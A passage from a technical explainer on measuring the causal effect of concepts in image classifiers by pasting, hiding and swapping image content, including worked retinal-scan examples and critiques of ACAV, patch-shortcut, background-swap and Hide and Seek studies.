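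Such a curve can also extend beyond the data. Brightness in their data ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, and they warn that results outside that range may be meaningless. Reducing a graded property to two values also causes errors. The celebrity photographs that Bjøru and colleagues used are labeled only as "young" or not, and their generator could make a person who was nearly old look slightly younger when it was supposed to change a different feature. If the classifier's answer then changed, the analyst would wrongly attribute that to the intended feature.

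A concept's measured effect on the probability also depends on the starting score. When the class is already well ahead, softmax makes the same rise in its logit change the probability far less, a problem known as saturation. Measuring the effect in logits avoids this problem.

Measuring the effect in logits does not help if the network itself treats two concepts as substitutes. For example, a network's "diseased" logit might be 3 if a retina shows bleeding, spots or both, and 0 otherwise. Adding spots to a clear retina raises the logit by 3, but removing them from a retina that also bleeds changes nothing. Since most retinas with spots also bleed, an analyst who removed spots but never added them would conclude that the network barely uses them.

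Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, therefore report adding and removing separately. For a concept $A$ and a classifier output $Y$, each equal to 1 or 0, their two scores are

$$\mathrm{SUF} = P(Y_{A \leftarrow 1} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 0), \qquad \mathrm{NEC} = P(Y_{A \leftarrow 0} = 0 \mid A = 1, Y = 1)$$

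where $Y_{A \leftarrow 1}$ is the output after an edit that adds the concept. The probability of sufficiency, SUF, starts with images that lack the concept and received the negative output, and gives the share that adding the concept would turn positive. The probability of necessity, NEC, starts with images that have the concept and received the positive output, and gives the share that would turn negative without it. In the invented retinal network, spots have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity close to 0.

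These scores count only label changes. A concept that raises a class's probability from 0.55 to 0.95 doesn't change the label, so it adds nothing to either score, though it contributes 0.40 to the concept effect. The scores also depend on how the image is edited, and Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their edits did not fully separate one attribute from another.

### What an average hides

A concept can matter much more in some images than in others. Bjøru and colleagues took faces without grey hair that their age classifier had labelled "young" and estimated the probability that grey hair would change the label to "old". It was 0.318 overall, but 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. It reached 0.814 for men with glasses, a group of only 43. They caution that the generated images with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the effect.

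The overall figure depends on the mix of men and women in the collection. About two-thirds of the faces here were women's, and with equal numbers of men and women the figure for the same classifier would have been about 0.38. Two analysts could therefore report different concept effects for one classifier and both be correct.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a concept raises the score by 0.4 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Bjøru and colleagues found a hint of such a mixture when they tested arched eyebrows on young women labelled "not attractive". Adding arched eyebrows changed the label to "attractive" for 3.4% of the women who lacked them, and removing them did so for 8.5% of those who had them. Arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, which suggests that adding them helps in nearly every case. The researchers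 suspect that correlated features influenced the TCAV score. Some disagreement was likely anyway, because TCAV tracks small changes in the classifier's score, while their method counts changes of label.

Medical researchers usually can't tell such cases apart, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6% of those not exposed. These figures would result if exposure harmed 5% of people and protected nobody, but also if it harmed 11% and protected 6%. Telling the cases apart is much easier with a classifier, since an analyst can run it on both versions of the same image and record the difference for each image. In the 90/10 bars experiment, Goyal and colleagues found that the network gave the same prediction for both colours of the same bar, so the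 average of zero did not come from opposite effects cancelling out.

They also give single-image effects for eyeglasses in classifiers that distinguish women from men. They trained one classifier on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. When they removed the glasses from one face, the classifier's probability for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. For another face and a classifier trained with a 60/40 split, the probability fell only from 0.94 to 0.92. *OCCAM* (2026) also removes one concept at a time from single images, then combines the results into a general account of the classifier. Keeping the individual results lets an analyst see whether an average effect of 0.1 comes from small changes in every image or large changes in a few.

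When concepts interact, their separate effects no longer add up to the total. Suppose a score is 0.1 with neither of two concepts, 0.2 with either one and 0.9 with both. Added alone, each concept contributes 0.1, yet adding both raises the score by 0.8. Removing either one from an image that has both lowers the score by 0.7. Rountree and colleagues use an equation that allows for this:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE} + \sum_j \mathrm{IE}_j + \mathrm{IE}_\mu$$

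Here TE is the total effect of a change to the input, $\mathrm{IE}_j$ is the part that passes through concept $j$, DE is any part that bypasses the concepts, and $\mathrm{IE}_\mu$ is the remainder due to interaction. They also train networks to make the concepts' contributions additive. An analyst given a finished classifier can't assume additivity, and may need to test important concepts in combination.

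### The choice of generating process

The Causal Concept Effect depends on how the concept gets into the image, which the small $g$ in its formula indicates. Goyal and colleagues contrast the natural process behind photographs of streets, which may be very complex, with the much simpler process of pasting a fixed picture of a car onto an existing photograph. A real car stands on the road, casts a shadow and may hide a bicycle behind it, while a pasted car may float slightly above the road and cast no shadow.

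If a classifier recognises cars partly by their shadows, a real car will affect its score more than a pasted one. If it reacts to the sharp outline of the cut-out, the pasted car may have the larger effect. Each result is the correct concept effect for the way the car came to be in the image, so the figure means little unless the analyst also describes that process. An advantage of pasting is that anyone can repeat it exactly, with the same car at the same size and in the same place.

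## Pasting a concept into an unchanged image

A paste test requires only a classifier, some images and an image editor. The analyst takes images that lack the concept, adds the concept to each one and compares the classifier's scores before and after. The steps are:

1. Choose images without the concept. The result applies to images like these, so a test on healthy retinas doesn't show what a cotton-wool spot would add to a retina that already bleeds.
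2. Choose an insert, such as a cotton-wool spot cut out of another photograph.
3. Fix the insert's size, position and blending. Blending means softening the insert's edge and matching its colours to the surroundings.
4. Run the classifier on each image before and after the edit, and record the logit and the label both times.
5. Average the differences in the logit, and count the labels that changed.

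The analyst should complete the third step before looking at any scores. Otherwise, they may be tempted to try different positions until the label changes, which would exaggerate the effect.

### Subtracting the effect of the edit

Any edit changes more than the concept. It covers part of the original image, for instance, and it may leave a visible edge. To measure these side effects, the analyst makes another edited version of each image with a control patch, which has the same size, place and blending as the insert but lacks the concept. For a cotton-wool spot, the control patch could be a piece of plain retina from the photograph that supplied the spot. If $x_i$ is an original image, $x_i^C$ the version with the concept and $x_i^P$ the version with the control patch, the corrected effect over $n$ images is

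$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[s(x_i^{C}) - s(x_i)\big] - \big[s(x_i^{P}) - s(x_i)\big]\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(x_i^{C}) - s(x_i^{P})\big]$$

The original image's score cancels out, so the corrected effect is the average difference in score between the two edited versions. Running the classifier on the original is still useful because it shows how much the edit alone changed the score.

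Suppose an analyst tests images of 50 healthy retinas, scoring each by its "diseased" logit minus its "healthy" logit. The average score is −2.0 before any edit, −1.7 with the control patch and −0.8 with the spot. The score rises by 1.2 with the spot and by 0.3 with the control patch, so the corrected effect of the spot is 0.9.

The effect varies between retinas, so another 50 retinas would give a different average. If the 50 corrected differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of their average is $1.5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.21$. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average, from 0.47 to 1.33. The classifier therefore responds to the spot, although the estimated size of the average response is uncertain by almost half in either direction.

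This precision comes from comparing each retina with itself. Suppose the scores of different retinas have a standard deviation of 3. If the analyst had pasted the spot into 50 retinas and the control patch into 50 others, the standard error would have been $3\sqrt{2/50} = 0.6$. The interval would have run from about −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

The analyst can treat labels the same way. If the spot changes 12 of the 50 labels and the control patch changes three of those 12, the concept accounts for nine changes, or 18% of the labels, with an interval from about 7% to 29%.

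An analyst who pastes the spot at ten positions in each of 50 retinas has 500 edited images but still only 50 retinas, and should average the ten results for each retina before calculating the standard error. If every edit uses the same spot, the confidence interval accounts for differences between retinas but not between spots. Using several spots from different patients would help account for differences between spots.

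### The Augmented Concept Activation Vector

Hassanpour and colleagues turned the paste test into a named method, the Augmented Concept Activation Vector (ACAV). It uses three sets of images. $T_P$ contains correctly classified images that have the concept, and $T_N$ contains correctly classified images that lack it. The third set, $A_C$, contains images from $T_N$ with the concept $C$ pasted in:

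$$A_C = \{a \oplus C : a \in T_N\}$$

Despite its name, the method does not fit a concept vector as TCAV does. It compares the network's activations before and after the paste. If $V_l$ is the list of activations that an original image produces in layer $l$, and $V_{la}$ is the list for the edited image, the average deviation is

$$\Delta V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|V_{la} - V_l\right|$$

Hassanpour and colleagues also define a label-change ratio, the number of images whose class changes divided by the number whose class stays the same. If the class changes for 40 of 50 images, the ratio is 4. If it changes for all of them, the ratio is undefined. In their results, they instead report the share of images whose class changes, which would be 80% in the first case.

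Their last measure is about the data. Rare lesions may have little influence on a network because it saw few examples of them, so they measure imbalance with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If $p_i$ is each lesion's share of the lesions in a collection, two equally common lesions give an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while a 90/10 split gives 0.33. A low value means that one lesion dominates. But the entropy is the same for every classifier trained on the collection, so it cannot show whether a particular classifier neglects the rare lesion. Hassanpour and colleagues give no entropy values in their results.

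The classifier was the small convolutional network described earlier. They trained it to separate healthy retinas from retinas with the two most severe grades of disease. They then pasted in cotton-wool spots, bleeding or "fatty dots", which are small yellowish deposits. Each subset had 50 images. One subset consisted of healthy retinas with a single pasted pattern close to a blood vessel, another of healthy retinas with several patterns, and another of retinas that already showed bleeding. The average deviations in the second-to-last layer were small:

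| Pasted pattern | Healthy retinas | Retinas with bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Fatty dots, single | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Fatty dots, multiple | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Cotton-wool spots, single | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cotton-wool spots, multiple | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Bleeding, single | 0.06 | not tested |
| Bleeding, multiple | 0.10 | not tested |

In a further test, the researchers pasted more lesions into each healthy retina image. Fatty dots and cotton-wool spots together changed 80% of the labels to "diabetes", and adding bleeding as well changed all of them.

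They also tested 253 brain scans, some with tumours and some without. They cut tumours out of some scans, scaled them to three sizes and pasted them into healthy scans. They then measured the angle between the edited scan's activations and the average activations of each class, where a smaller angle means a closer match:

| Pasted tumour | Angle to healthy average | Angle to tumour average |
|---|---|---|
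| Small | 14° | 31° |
| Medium | 29° | 9° |
| Large | 47° | 3° |

The network classified every scan with a large pasted tumour as a tumour case, but only a few of those with a small one. Hassanpour and colleagues attribute this to the training scans, which mostly showed large tumours. If so, the test revealed a weakness that matters to patients, since doctors most want to catch tumours while they are small.

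### What these experiments establish

The 80% result is relevant to the retinal confounding problem because most of the labels changed even though the edited retinas had spots and fatty dots but no bleeding. If this test also used 50 images, the 95% interval would be about 67% to 89%, so chance would not be a plausible explanation.

The edit itself might have caused the change, though. Hassanpour and colleagues report no control patch, so the network might have responded the same way to any bright patch with an edge. The same problem applies to the brain scans, where a larger tumour also means a larger edit. The edited scans did end up close to the tumour average, which a random disturbance might not achieve, but a network trained on only two classes may have few other directions in which its activations can move. The 80% figure covers fatty dots and cotton-wool spots together, so the effect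 of the cotton-wool spots alone is unknown.

A shift in the activations also does not imply a changed decision. The last layer multiplies the activations by weights, so for an output with weights $w$, a shift $\Delta V$ changes the logit by $w \cdot \Delta V$. If the weights are (1, 0), a shift of (0, 5) has no effect on the logit, while a smaller shift of (0.5, 0) raises it by 0.5. Hassanpour and colleagues had the logits for every edited image and could have reported the change in the logits.

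The published deviations also appear to measure something other than what the formula defines. They roughly equal the difference between two averages, such as 0.864 − 0.831 = 0.033 for a single cotton-wool spot, and the column headings call these averages norms, meaning vector lengths. But a vector can change direction without changing length. If the activations go from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the length stays 5, while the formula gives a deviation of 1.41. If the columns do contain lengths, the published figures can understate the formula's deviation but cannot overstate it.

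The angle labels are also unclear. In the retinal results, "layer n−1, healthy" appears twice for the same lesions, with 41° and 37°, and "layer n−2, diabetes" appears twice, with 26° and 11°. Each layer was probably meant to have one pair of rows, but readers have to guess.

The brain-scan angles conflict. The angle between two vectors can't exceed the sum of their angles to a third, so the angles for medium tumours imply that the healthy and tumour averages are at most 29 + 9 = 38 degrees apart. By the same rule, the angles for large tumours imply that the averages are at least 47 − 3 = 44 degrees apart. The averages may have differed between tumour sizes, or some figures may be wrong. The trend with tumour size is clear and agrees with the labels, but the individual angles are not reliable.

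Several other details are missing or unclear:

- There are no standard errors or confidence intervals.
- In one place the authors describe the output layer as five neurons, and in another as a single softmax neuron. A softmax over a single output always equals 1, so the latter can't be literally correct.
- They counted outputs above 0.6 as healthy and below 0.4 as unhealthy, but do not report how many edited images fell in between.
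- They describe the 3,200 photographs, from a collection called RFMiD, as divided into a healthy class and four grades of diabetic disease. Yet *Multi-Modal AI for Multi-Label Retinal Disease Prediction Using OCT and Fundus Images* and *LiteFeatNet* both describe RFMiD as having labels for 46 retinal conditions, so the source of the severity grades is unclear.

Hassanpour and colleagues compare ACAV with TCAV only in words. They correctly note that ACAV has the useful advantage of needing no additional linear classifier and no separate collection of concept images. They did not run TCAV on the same network, so their results do not show that ACAV is more accurate. They also describe TCAV as manipulating the concept while keeping other factors constant, although TCAV does not edit any images. A medical expert confirmed that the findings matched what practitioners see in hospitals. This is reassuring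 about the network but weak evidence for the method, because a correct test of a badly trained network would produce results that surprised the expert.

The journal *Computer Science* published a later version of the paper on 18 October 2025. In it, Hassanpour and colleagues report the same numbers and repeated labels, and still include no control patch, error estimates or numerical comparison with TCAV. The idea of pasting a lesion into an otherwise unchanged retinal image is sound, and repeating the experiment with control patches and logits would take little extra work.

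### Patches that reveal shortcuts

A paste test covers only the concepts the analyst thinks of testing. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, make the same objection to TCAV and linear probes. They instead search and label the network's internal components. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, used a simpler network to find inserts worth testing.

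The researchers tested how a network decides whether a street photograph shows a car. The network was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and they used only its outputs. The simpler network was a BagNet, which scores small squares of the image separately and averages the results, so anyone can see which squares counted as evidence for "car". The researchers looked for squares that scored in the top 1% for "car" although the pixel labels showed no car there. These squares showed trash cans and a curb, among other things.

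Rosenzweig and colleagues then copied each square to 198 positions in the photograph it came from, one position at a time, and ran the ResNet-50 on each result. Among photographs without cars, the share that the network labelled "car" rose from 10% to 20%. The original square stayed in place, so this measures the effect of an extra copy in a new position, whereas an ordinary paste test measures the effect of adding a concept that was absent.

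Their controls show how much the choice of control patch matters. These are the average numbers of positions, out of 198, at which an insert changed the label to "car":

| Insert | Positions that changed the label |
|---|---|
| Suspected shortcut | 20.6 |
| Ordinary square without a car | 11.9 |
| Shortcut replaced by its average colour | 8.0 |
| Shortcut with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

The layout of the published results makes it somewhat unclear which network these figures describe, but 20.6 of 198 positions is about 10%, which fits the ResNet-50's rise from 10% to 20%.

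Shuffling the pixels keeps the square's colours but destroys any object in it, and averaging them leaves a plain block. Both controls mainly measure the effect of the edge and other artefacts. The researchers call these artefacts minor, but by these figures they account for 26% or 39% of the shortcut's effect, depending on the control. Without a control patch, the measured effect of the trash cans and curbs would have included this share.

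The ordinary squares control for something different because they contain real pieces of street. Subtracting their result leaves 8.7 positions, the extra effect of the concept squares compared with other scenery. Subtracting the shuffled result instead leaves 15.3 positions, the effect of having recognisable content in the square. Both measures are reasonable, so a report of a paste test should state exactly what the control patch contained.

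The effect also depended on position. Inserts near the bottom of the picture, where cars usually are, often changed the label, especially on the side with oncoming traffic. Inserts above street level had almost no effect. A test at a single position could therefore have shown a large effect or almost none, depending on where the analyst put the square.

### Keeping the object and changing the background

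The same kind of editing can measure the effect of the context if the analyst keeps the object and replaces the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet-9, a collection of photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out each object and put it on a background from another photograph. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from a photograph of the object's own class, while in Mixed-Rand it comes from a randomly chosen class.

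They measured reliance on the background as the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so Mixed-Same serves as a control patch. A ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. The controlled background effect is therefore 6.0 percentage points, but it would have appeared to be 19.9 if Mixed-Rand had been compared with the originals.

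The gap was 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine-class data. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found similar results on a subset of the same pictures. Its accuracies imply gaps of 5.8 points for a ResNet-50, 9.4 for an EfficientNet and 5.6 for a vision transformer, so the transformer still depended on backgrounds despite being a newer type of network.

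An average gap can hide much larger effects. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network output the background's class. A few backgrounds from insect photographs made the network output "insect" for up to 52% of other objects. An analyst who chose the background after seeing the scores could make almost any network look dependent on the background.

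*Inference Dynamics*, from November 2026, uses the same pictures but matches each Mixed-Same image to the Mixed-Rand image with the same object in the same place and at the same size, then compares the two logits. This is more precise than the accuracy gap because it gives a result for every object rather than one for the whole collection. As a stricter comparison, the paper also uses a version with the object on a neutral background.

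Image editors based on generative models now make it easy to produce many backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tested CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the class name that fits it best. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 classes and used an editing model to put every object on 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a living room and a railway track. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, though some classes were hardly affected and others lost more than 50 points. The paper's supplement lists the classes that CLIP tends to predict for each background, such as "locomotive" for railway tracks and "Arabian camel" for desert.

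Agarwal and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a model relied on the background. Their example is CounterAnimals, a benchmark that sorts unedited animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set, with the hard set meant to show unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. But when they hid parts of each image to find which regions drove the model's answer, they attributed only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones to the background. Far more errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Unedited photographs taken in different places also differ in pose and viewpoint, and these differences confounded the measured effect of context.

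One study attributed 14% to 36% of the errors on its own edited pictures to the background, depending on which of 18 models was tested. When the object was smaller, the range rose to between 28% and 51%. CLIP, for instance, classified a shrunken African elephant on a railway track as a freight car. Analysts should therefore test inserts at several sizes, because the relative influence of object and background changes with size.

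These percentages don't measure the causal effect of the background, though. Suppose a model recognises a chimpanzee in the forest but calls the same chimpanzee a siamang, another ape, on a beach. The new background changed the answer, even if the model's evidence for "siamang" came from the face. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals, while a comparison of matched images would count it as an effect of the edit. The 23.8-point drop compares edited pictures with unedited ones, so it also includes any harm from the editing itself. In a survey, 41 people rated how well the edits had preserved the objects at an average of 4.86 out of 5, but a classifier may react to changes that people don't notice. A control set in which the editing model replaced each background with another of the same kind would help separate this harm from the effect of a different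 kind of background.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch between object and background. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the gaps and inserted objects from other classes. They ranked how far each object's class was from the background's original class by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use for the two classes. In the 35 models they tested, accuracy fell steadily as the classes grew further apart, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairings. The decline persisted in every model after they adjusted statistically for the object's position, size and edge sharpness. Every picture in this comparison is a composite, so a general drop in accuracy from pasting cannot explain the trend.

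The trend depends on how one defines distance. Accuracy also declined steadily with distances based on several other image models, but not with those based on word meanings. Although accuracy fell with distance on average, it rose on a minority of backgrounds. Natural scenes mostly made distant objects harder to recognise, while scenes with human surroundings more often made them easier to recognise.

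### Crossing the concept with its context

To measure how a concept and its context work together, the analyst can vary both in the same experiment. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of instructions to language models, gives the standard definition of a full-factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. With one concept and one part of the context, each either present or absent, there are four combinations. Suppose an analyst pastes cotton-wool spots and bleeding into the same 50 healthy retinas and obtains these average scores:

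| | No bleeding | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| No spots | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Spots | −0.6 | 1.7 |

Spots raise the score by 0.9 without bleeding and by 0.2 with it. Write $s_{11}$ for the score with both lesions, $s_{10}$ for spots alone, $s_{01}$ for bleeding alone and $s_{00}$ for neither. The main effect of spots is the average of the two differences:

$$\frac{(s_{10} - s_{00}) + (s_{11} - s_{01})}{2} = \frac{0.9 + 0.2}{2} = 0.55$$

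Bleeding raises the score by 3.0 without spots and by 2.3 with them, so its main effect is 2.65. The interaction is the difference between the effect of spots with bleeding and their effect without it:

$$(s_{11} - s_{01}) - (s_{10} - s_{00}) = 0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$$

The negative sign means that the two lesions partly substitute for each other. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) shows algebraically that the interaction cancels out of both main effects in a design of this form. The main effect of 0.55 therefore does not show that spots matter more than four times as much on a retina without bleeding as on one with it, so the analyst should also report the separate differences.

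Each retina should have two edits in all four versions, with a control patch wherever a lesion is absent. Without control patches, the version with both lesions would have two edits and the version with neither would have none, so the side effects of editing would affect the results. The analyst can calculate the interaction for each retina and find its standard error as before. An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect, with a standard error twice as large if the four scores vary equally and independently.

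The interaction also depends on the choice of score. If spots and bleeding each add 2 to a logit that starts at zero, there is no interaction in the logits. But the probabilities are 0.50 with neither lesion, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so spots add 0.38 without bleeding and only 0.10 with it. An analyst who worked with probabilities might conclude that the network treats the lesions as substitutes, even though softmax alone produced the pattern.

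For objects and backgrounds, the four combinations could be a cow in a pasture, a cow on a beach, an empty pasture and an empty beach, with the "cow" logit as the score. The empty scenes matter because a background can raise the score on its own. Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from photographs and found that six 1,000-class models still predicted the missing object in 13.3% of them on average.

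Hassanpour and colleagues came close to a crossed design. They ran their network on healthy retinas as they were, with fatty dots and cotton-wool spots added, with bleeding added, and with all of these lesions added. The dots and spots changed 80% of the labels and the full combination changed all of them, but they don't report how many labels bleeding changed alone, so readers can't calculate what the dots and spots add to a bleeding retina. If bleeding alone changed nearly all the labels, the other lesions would have almost none left to change, though the logits would still show the difference.

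## Hiding a concept that is already in the image

When a photograph already shows a cotton-wool spot, an analyst can run the experiment in reverse by covering the spot and measuring how far the "diseased" score falls. If $x$ is an image that contains the concept $C$, and $x^{\backslash C}$ is the same image with the concept covered, the effect of hiding is

$$s(x) - s(x^{\backslash C})$$

The concept already appears at its natural size and place, so the analyst doesn't have to paste it in. But someone has to find it in every image, decide how much to cover and choose what to put there instead.

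Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, ran an early test of this kind on everyday photographs. They removed one object at a time, filled the gap with an image-completion network and ran a classifier that scores 80 kinds of object. In 34% of cases, removing some other object lowered a class's score more than removing the object of that class. For example, the classifier often failed to recognise a keyboard without a monitor nearby. Such tests need only the classifier's outputs, so methods like *OCCAM* can work on models whose weights are secret.

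### Why hiding and pasting can disagree

A hiding test averages over images that naturally contain the concept, while a paste test averages over images that lack it. The two groups usually differ in context. Take the invented retinal network from the crossed experiment, in which spots raise the score by 0.9 without bleeding and by 0.2 with it. Suppose that 90% of the photographs with spots show bleeding, against 30% of those without. Even with perfect edits, the two tests would give

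$$\text{hiding: } 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27 \qquad \text{pasting: } 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

If half of the photographs have spots, the concept effect over the whole collection is the average of the two, 0.48. An analyst who pasted spots only into healthy retinas would get 0.9. All four figures are correct for the images they cover.

Hiding gives the smallest figure here because the two lesions partly substitute for each other. Derivatives have the same problem, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows with a tiny network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero, so TCAV would miss both inputs too.

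Searching for the most important region does not solve this. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested explanation methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the full output. A method that looks for the smallest region that preserves the output tended to select one patch and leave out the other. Hiding two cues separately and then together would show that either one is enough, but the analyst has to suspect this before running the test.

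### What a mask covers and what it gives away

A mask can also hide some of the context. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) hid either the lungs or everything else in chest X-rays and tested networks that detect five conditions. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

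When the images showed only the lungs, cropped to their exact outline, the AUC was near or below 0.5 for some conditions. It rose considerably when the images showed a rectangle around the lungs, which includes nearby structures such as the heart. Some of those structures are legitimate evidence, since doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by looking at the heart. Still, a radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, which suggests that the networks were using cues that doctors don't. However, the resident saw a small sample, and the blank area itself may also affect a network's output.

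The shape of a mask can reveal the correct class. Sourget and colleagues also tested networks for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors assess from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, against 0.78 for those given only the disc. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible region in one class of images, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks apparently responded to the size of the region, whereas doctors look at the proportions inside it.

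In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) covered the people in everyday photographs with rectangles and trained a network to predict whether each person was labeled "male" or "female". It reached an AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.934 on the original photographs. White silhouettes on a black background gave 0.748. Because they trained a new network for each kind of mask, these figures show how much information about the label remains in the masked images, not how much an existing classifier relies on a person's appearance.

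### How Hide and Seek works

*Hide and Seek*, a method from researchers at Arizona State University, automates the whole test. The user supplies a collection of images and the concept's name, and needs no labelled examples.

The method uses SigLIP, a vision-language model that converts text and images into vectors that are similar when the text fits the image. It turns a phrase such as "a photo of a person smiling" into a vector and subtracts the average vector of many unrelated words, which removes an offset between text and image vectors. It then makes the vectors of all the concepts on the user's list perpendicular to one another, so each concept's vector depends partly on the other concepts listed.

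Next, the method retrieves the 50 images that best match the concept vector $v_C$. It divides each image into square patches, compares every patch with $v_C$ and selects those whose similarity exceeds

$$\tau_C = \mu_C + 1.5\,\sigma_C$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the patch similarities. This selects about 7% of the patches. Because the threshold is relative, the share should be similar for an earring and for long hair, so the mask may cover too much around a small concept and too little of a large one.

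The method can fill the selected patches in seven ways:

- a heavy blur, which removes detail but largely keeps the average colour
- solid black
- solid white
- the average colour of ImageNet photographs
- dark random noise
- the same noise, blurred
- a hue shift, which replaces each colour with its complement but keeps texture and shape

To choose among them, it checks which filling changes SigLIP's vector for the image most nearly in the direction of the concept. If $\phi$ converts an image to its vector and $\tilde{x}_f$ is the image with filling $f$, the chosen version is

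$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_f\ \cos\left(\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}_f),\ v_C\right)$$

The method chooses the filling without using the classifier under test, so it cannot exaggerate an effect by picking the filling that disrupts the classifier most. But it may hide one concept with black patches and another with a blur, and it has no control mask covering an equally large area without the concept. It therefore attributes any effect of the filling itself to the concept.

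The local attribution, for a single image, is the fall in the class probability $M$:

$$\mathrm{Local}(C, x) = M(x) - M(\tilde{x})$$

The global attribution is the average fall over the $K = 50$ images, divided by the standard deviation $s_C$ of the local values:

$$\mathrm{Global}(C) = \frac{1}{s_C} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[M(x_i) - M(\tilde{x}_i)\right]$$

The researchers leave out images with a poor mask, such as one that covers everything. They divide by $s_C$ to give a low score to concepts that SigLIP locates badly or that the collection lacks.

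Dividing by the standard deviation makes the score depend on how consistent a concept's effect is, as well as how large it is. If hiding one concept lowers the probability by 0.10 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, its global attribution is 2. If hiding another lowers it by 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 0.30, its attribution is only 1, although its average effect is three times as large. A concept that matters greatly in some images and little in others therefore loses rank, even if every mask is perfect. The researchers advise users to compare the ranking of concepts and not the individual values, but consistency affects the ranking too. Readers who want only the average effect can use the figure before the division.

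### Agreement with the reference values

To evaluate the method, the researchers trained three networks on CelebA and on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. They compared it with TCAV and with post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBMs). A PCBM approximates a classifier with a simple model that uses named concepts, and that model's weights serve as the attributions.

To get a reference ranking, they took 100 images with each concept, filled the concept's outline with black and averaged the fall in probability. They compared each method's ranking with the reference using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. CelebA had 52 pairs of class and concept, and COCO-Stuff had 2,060.

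| Dataset and network | Hide and Seek | TCAV | Best PCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
| CelebA, vision transformer | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.168 |
| COCO-Stuff, vision transformer | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

*Hide and Seek* came first in every row, but its lead was much smaller on COCO-Stuff, where it scored only 0.257 against 0.214 with ConvNeXt.

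The comparison favours a masking method because the reference values also come from masking. If the network reacts to blank patches, or if another cue is enough to determine the decision, the reference and the method will be wrong in the same way. TCAV measures the response to a small change in the network's internal activations, so it could measure this perfectly and still rank the concepts differently from the reference.

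Even 0.615 is modest given this advantage. The method and the reference both hide the concept and record the fall in probability. They differ only in the choice of images, the mask, the filling and the division by $s_C$, so these details evidently change the ranking a lot. Some of the disagreement on COCO-Stuff may come from the reference, because the researchers had no human outlines for these concepts and used automatic detection and segmentation. In a calibration test, the detector's boxes had a mean overlap of 0.67 with human-drawn boxes.

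The competing methods were also at a disadvantage on COCO-Stuff because their concept examples came from Broden, a separate dataset, while *Hide and Seek* retrieved its images from COCO-Stuff itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that concept vectors can change greatly depending on the source of the example images.

The choice of vision-language model matters even more. When the researchers replaced SigLIP with CLIP and kept the same processing, the correlation for ResNet-18 on CelebA fell from 0.615 to 0.237, below TCAV's 0.319. With the processing that worked best for CLIP, it was 0.409. The researchers recommend SigLIP based on these same comparisons, so the headline figure may be somewhat optimistic for a new dataset.

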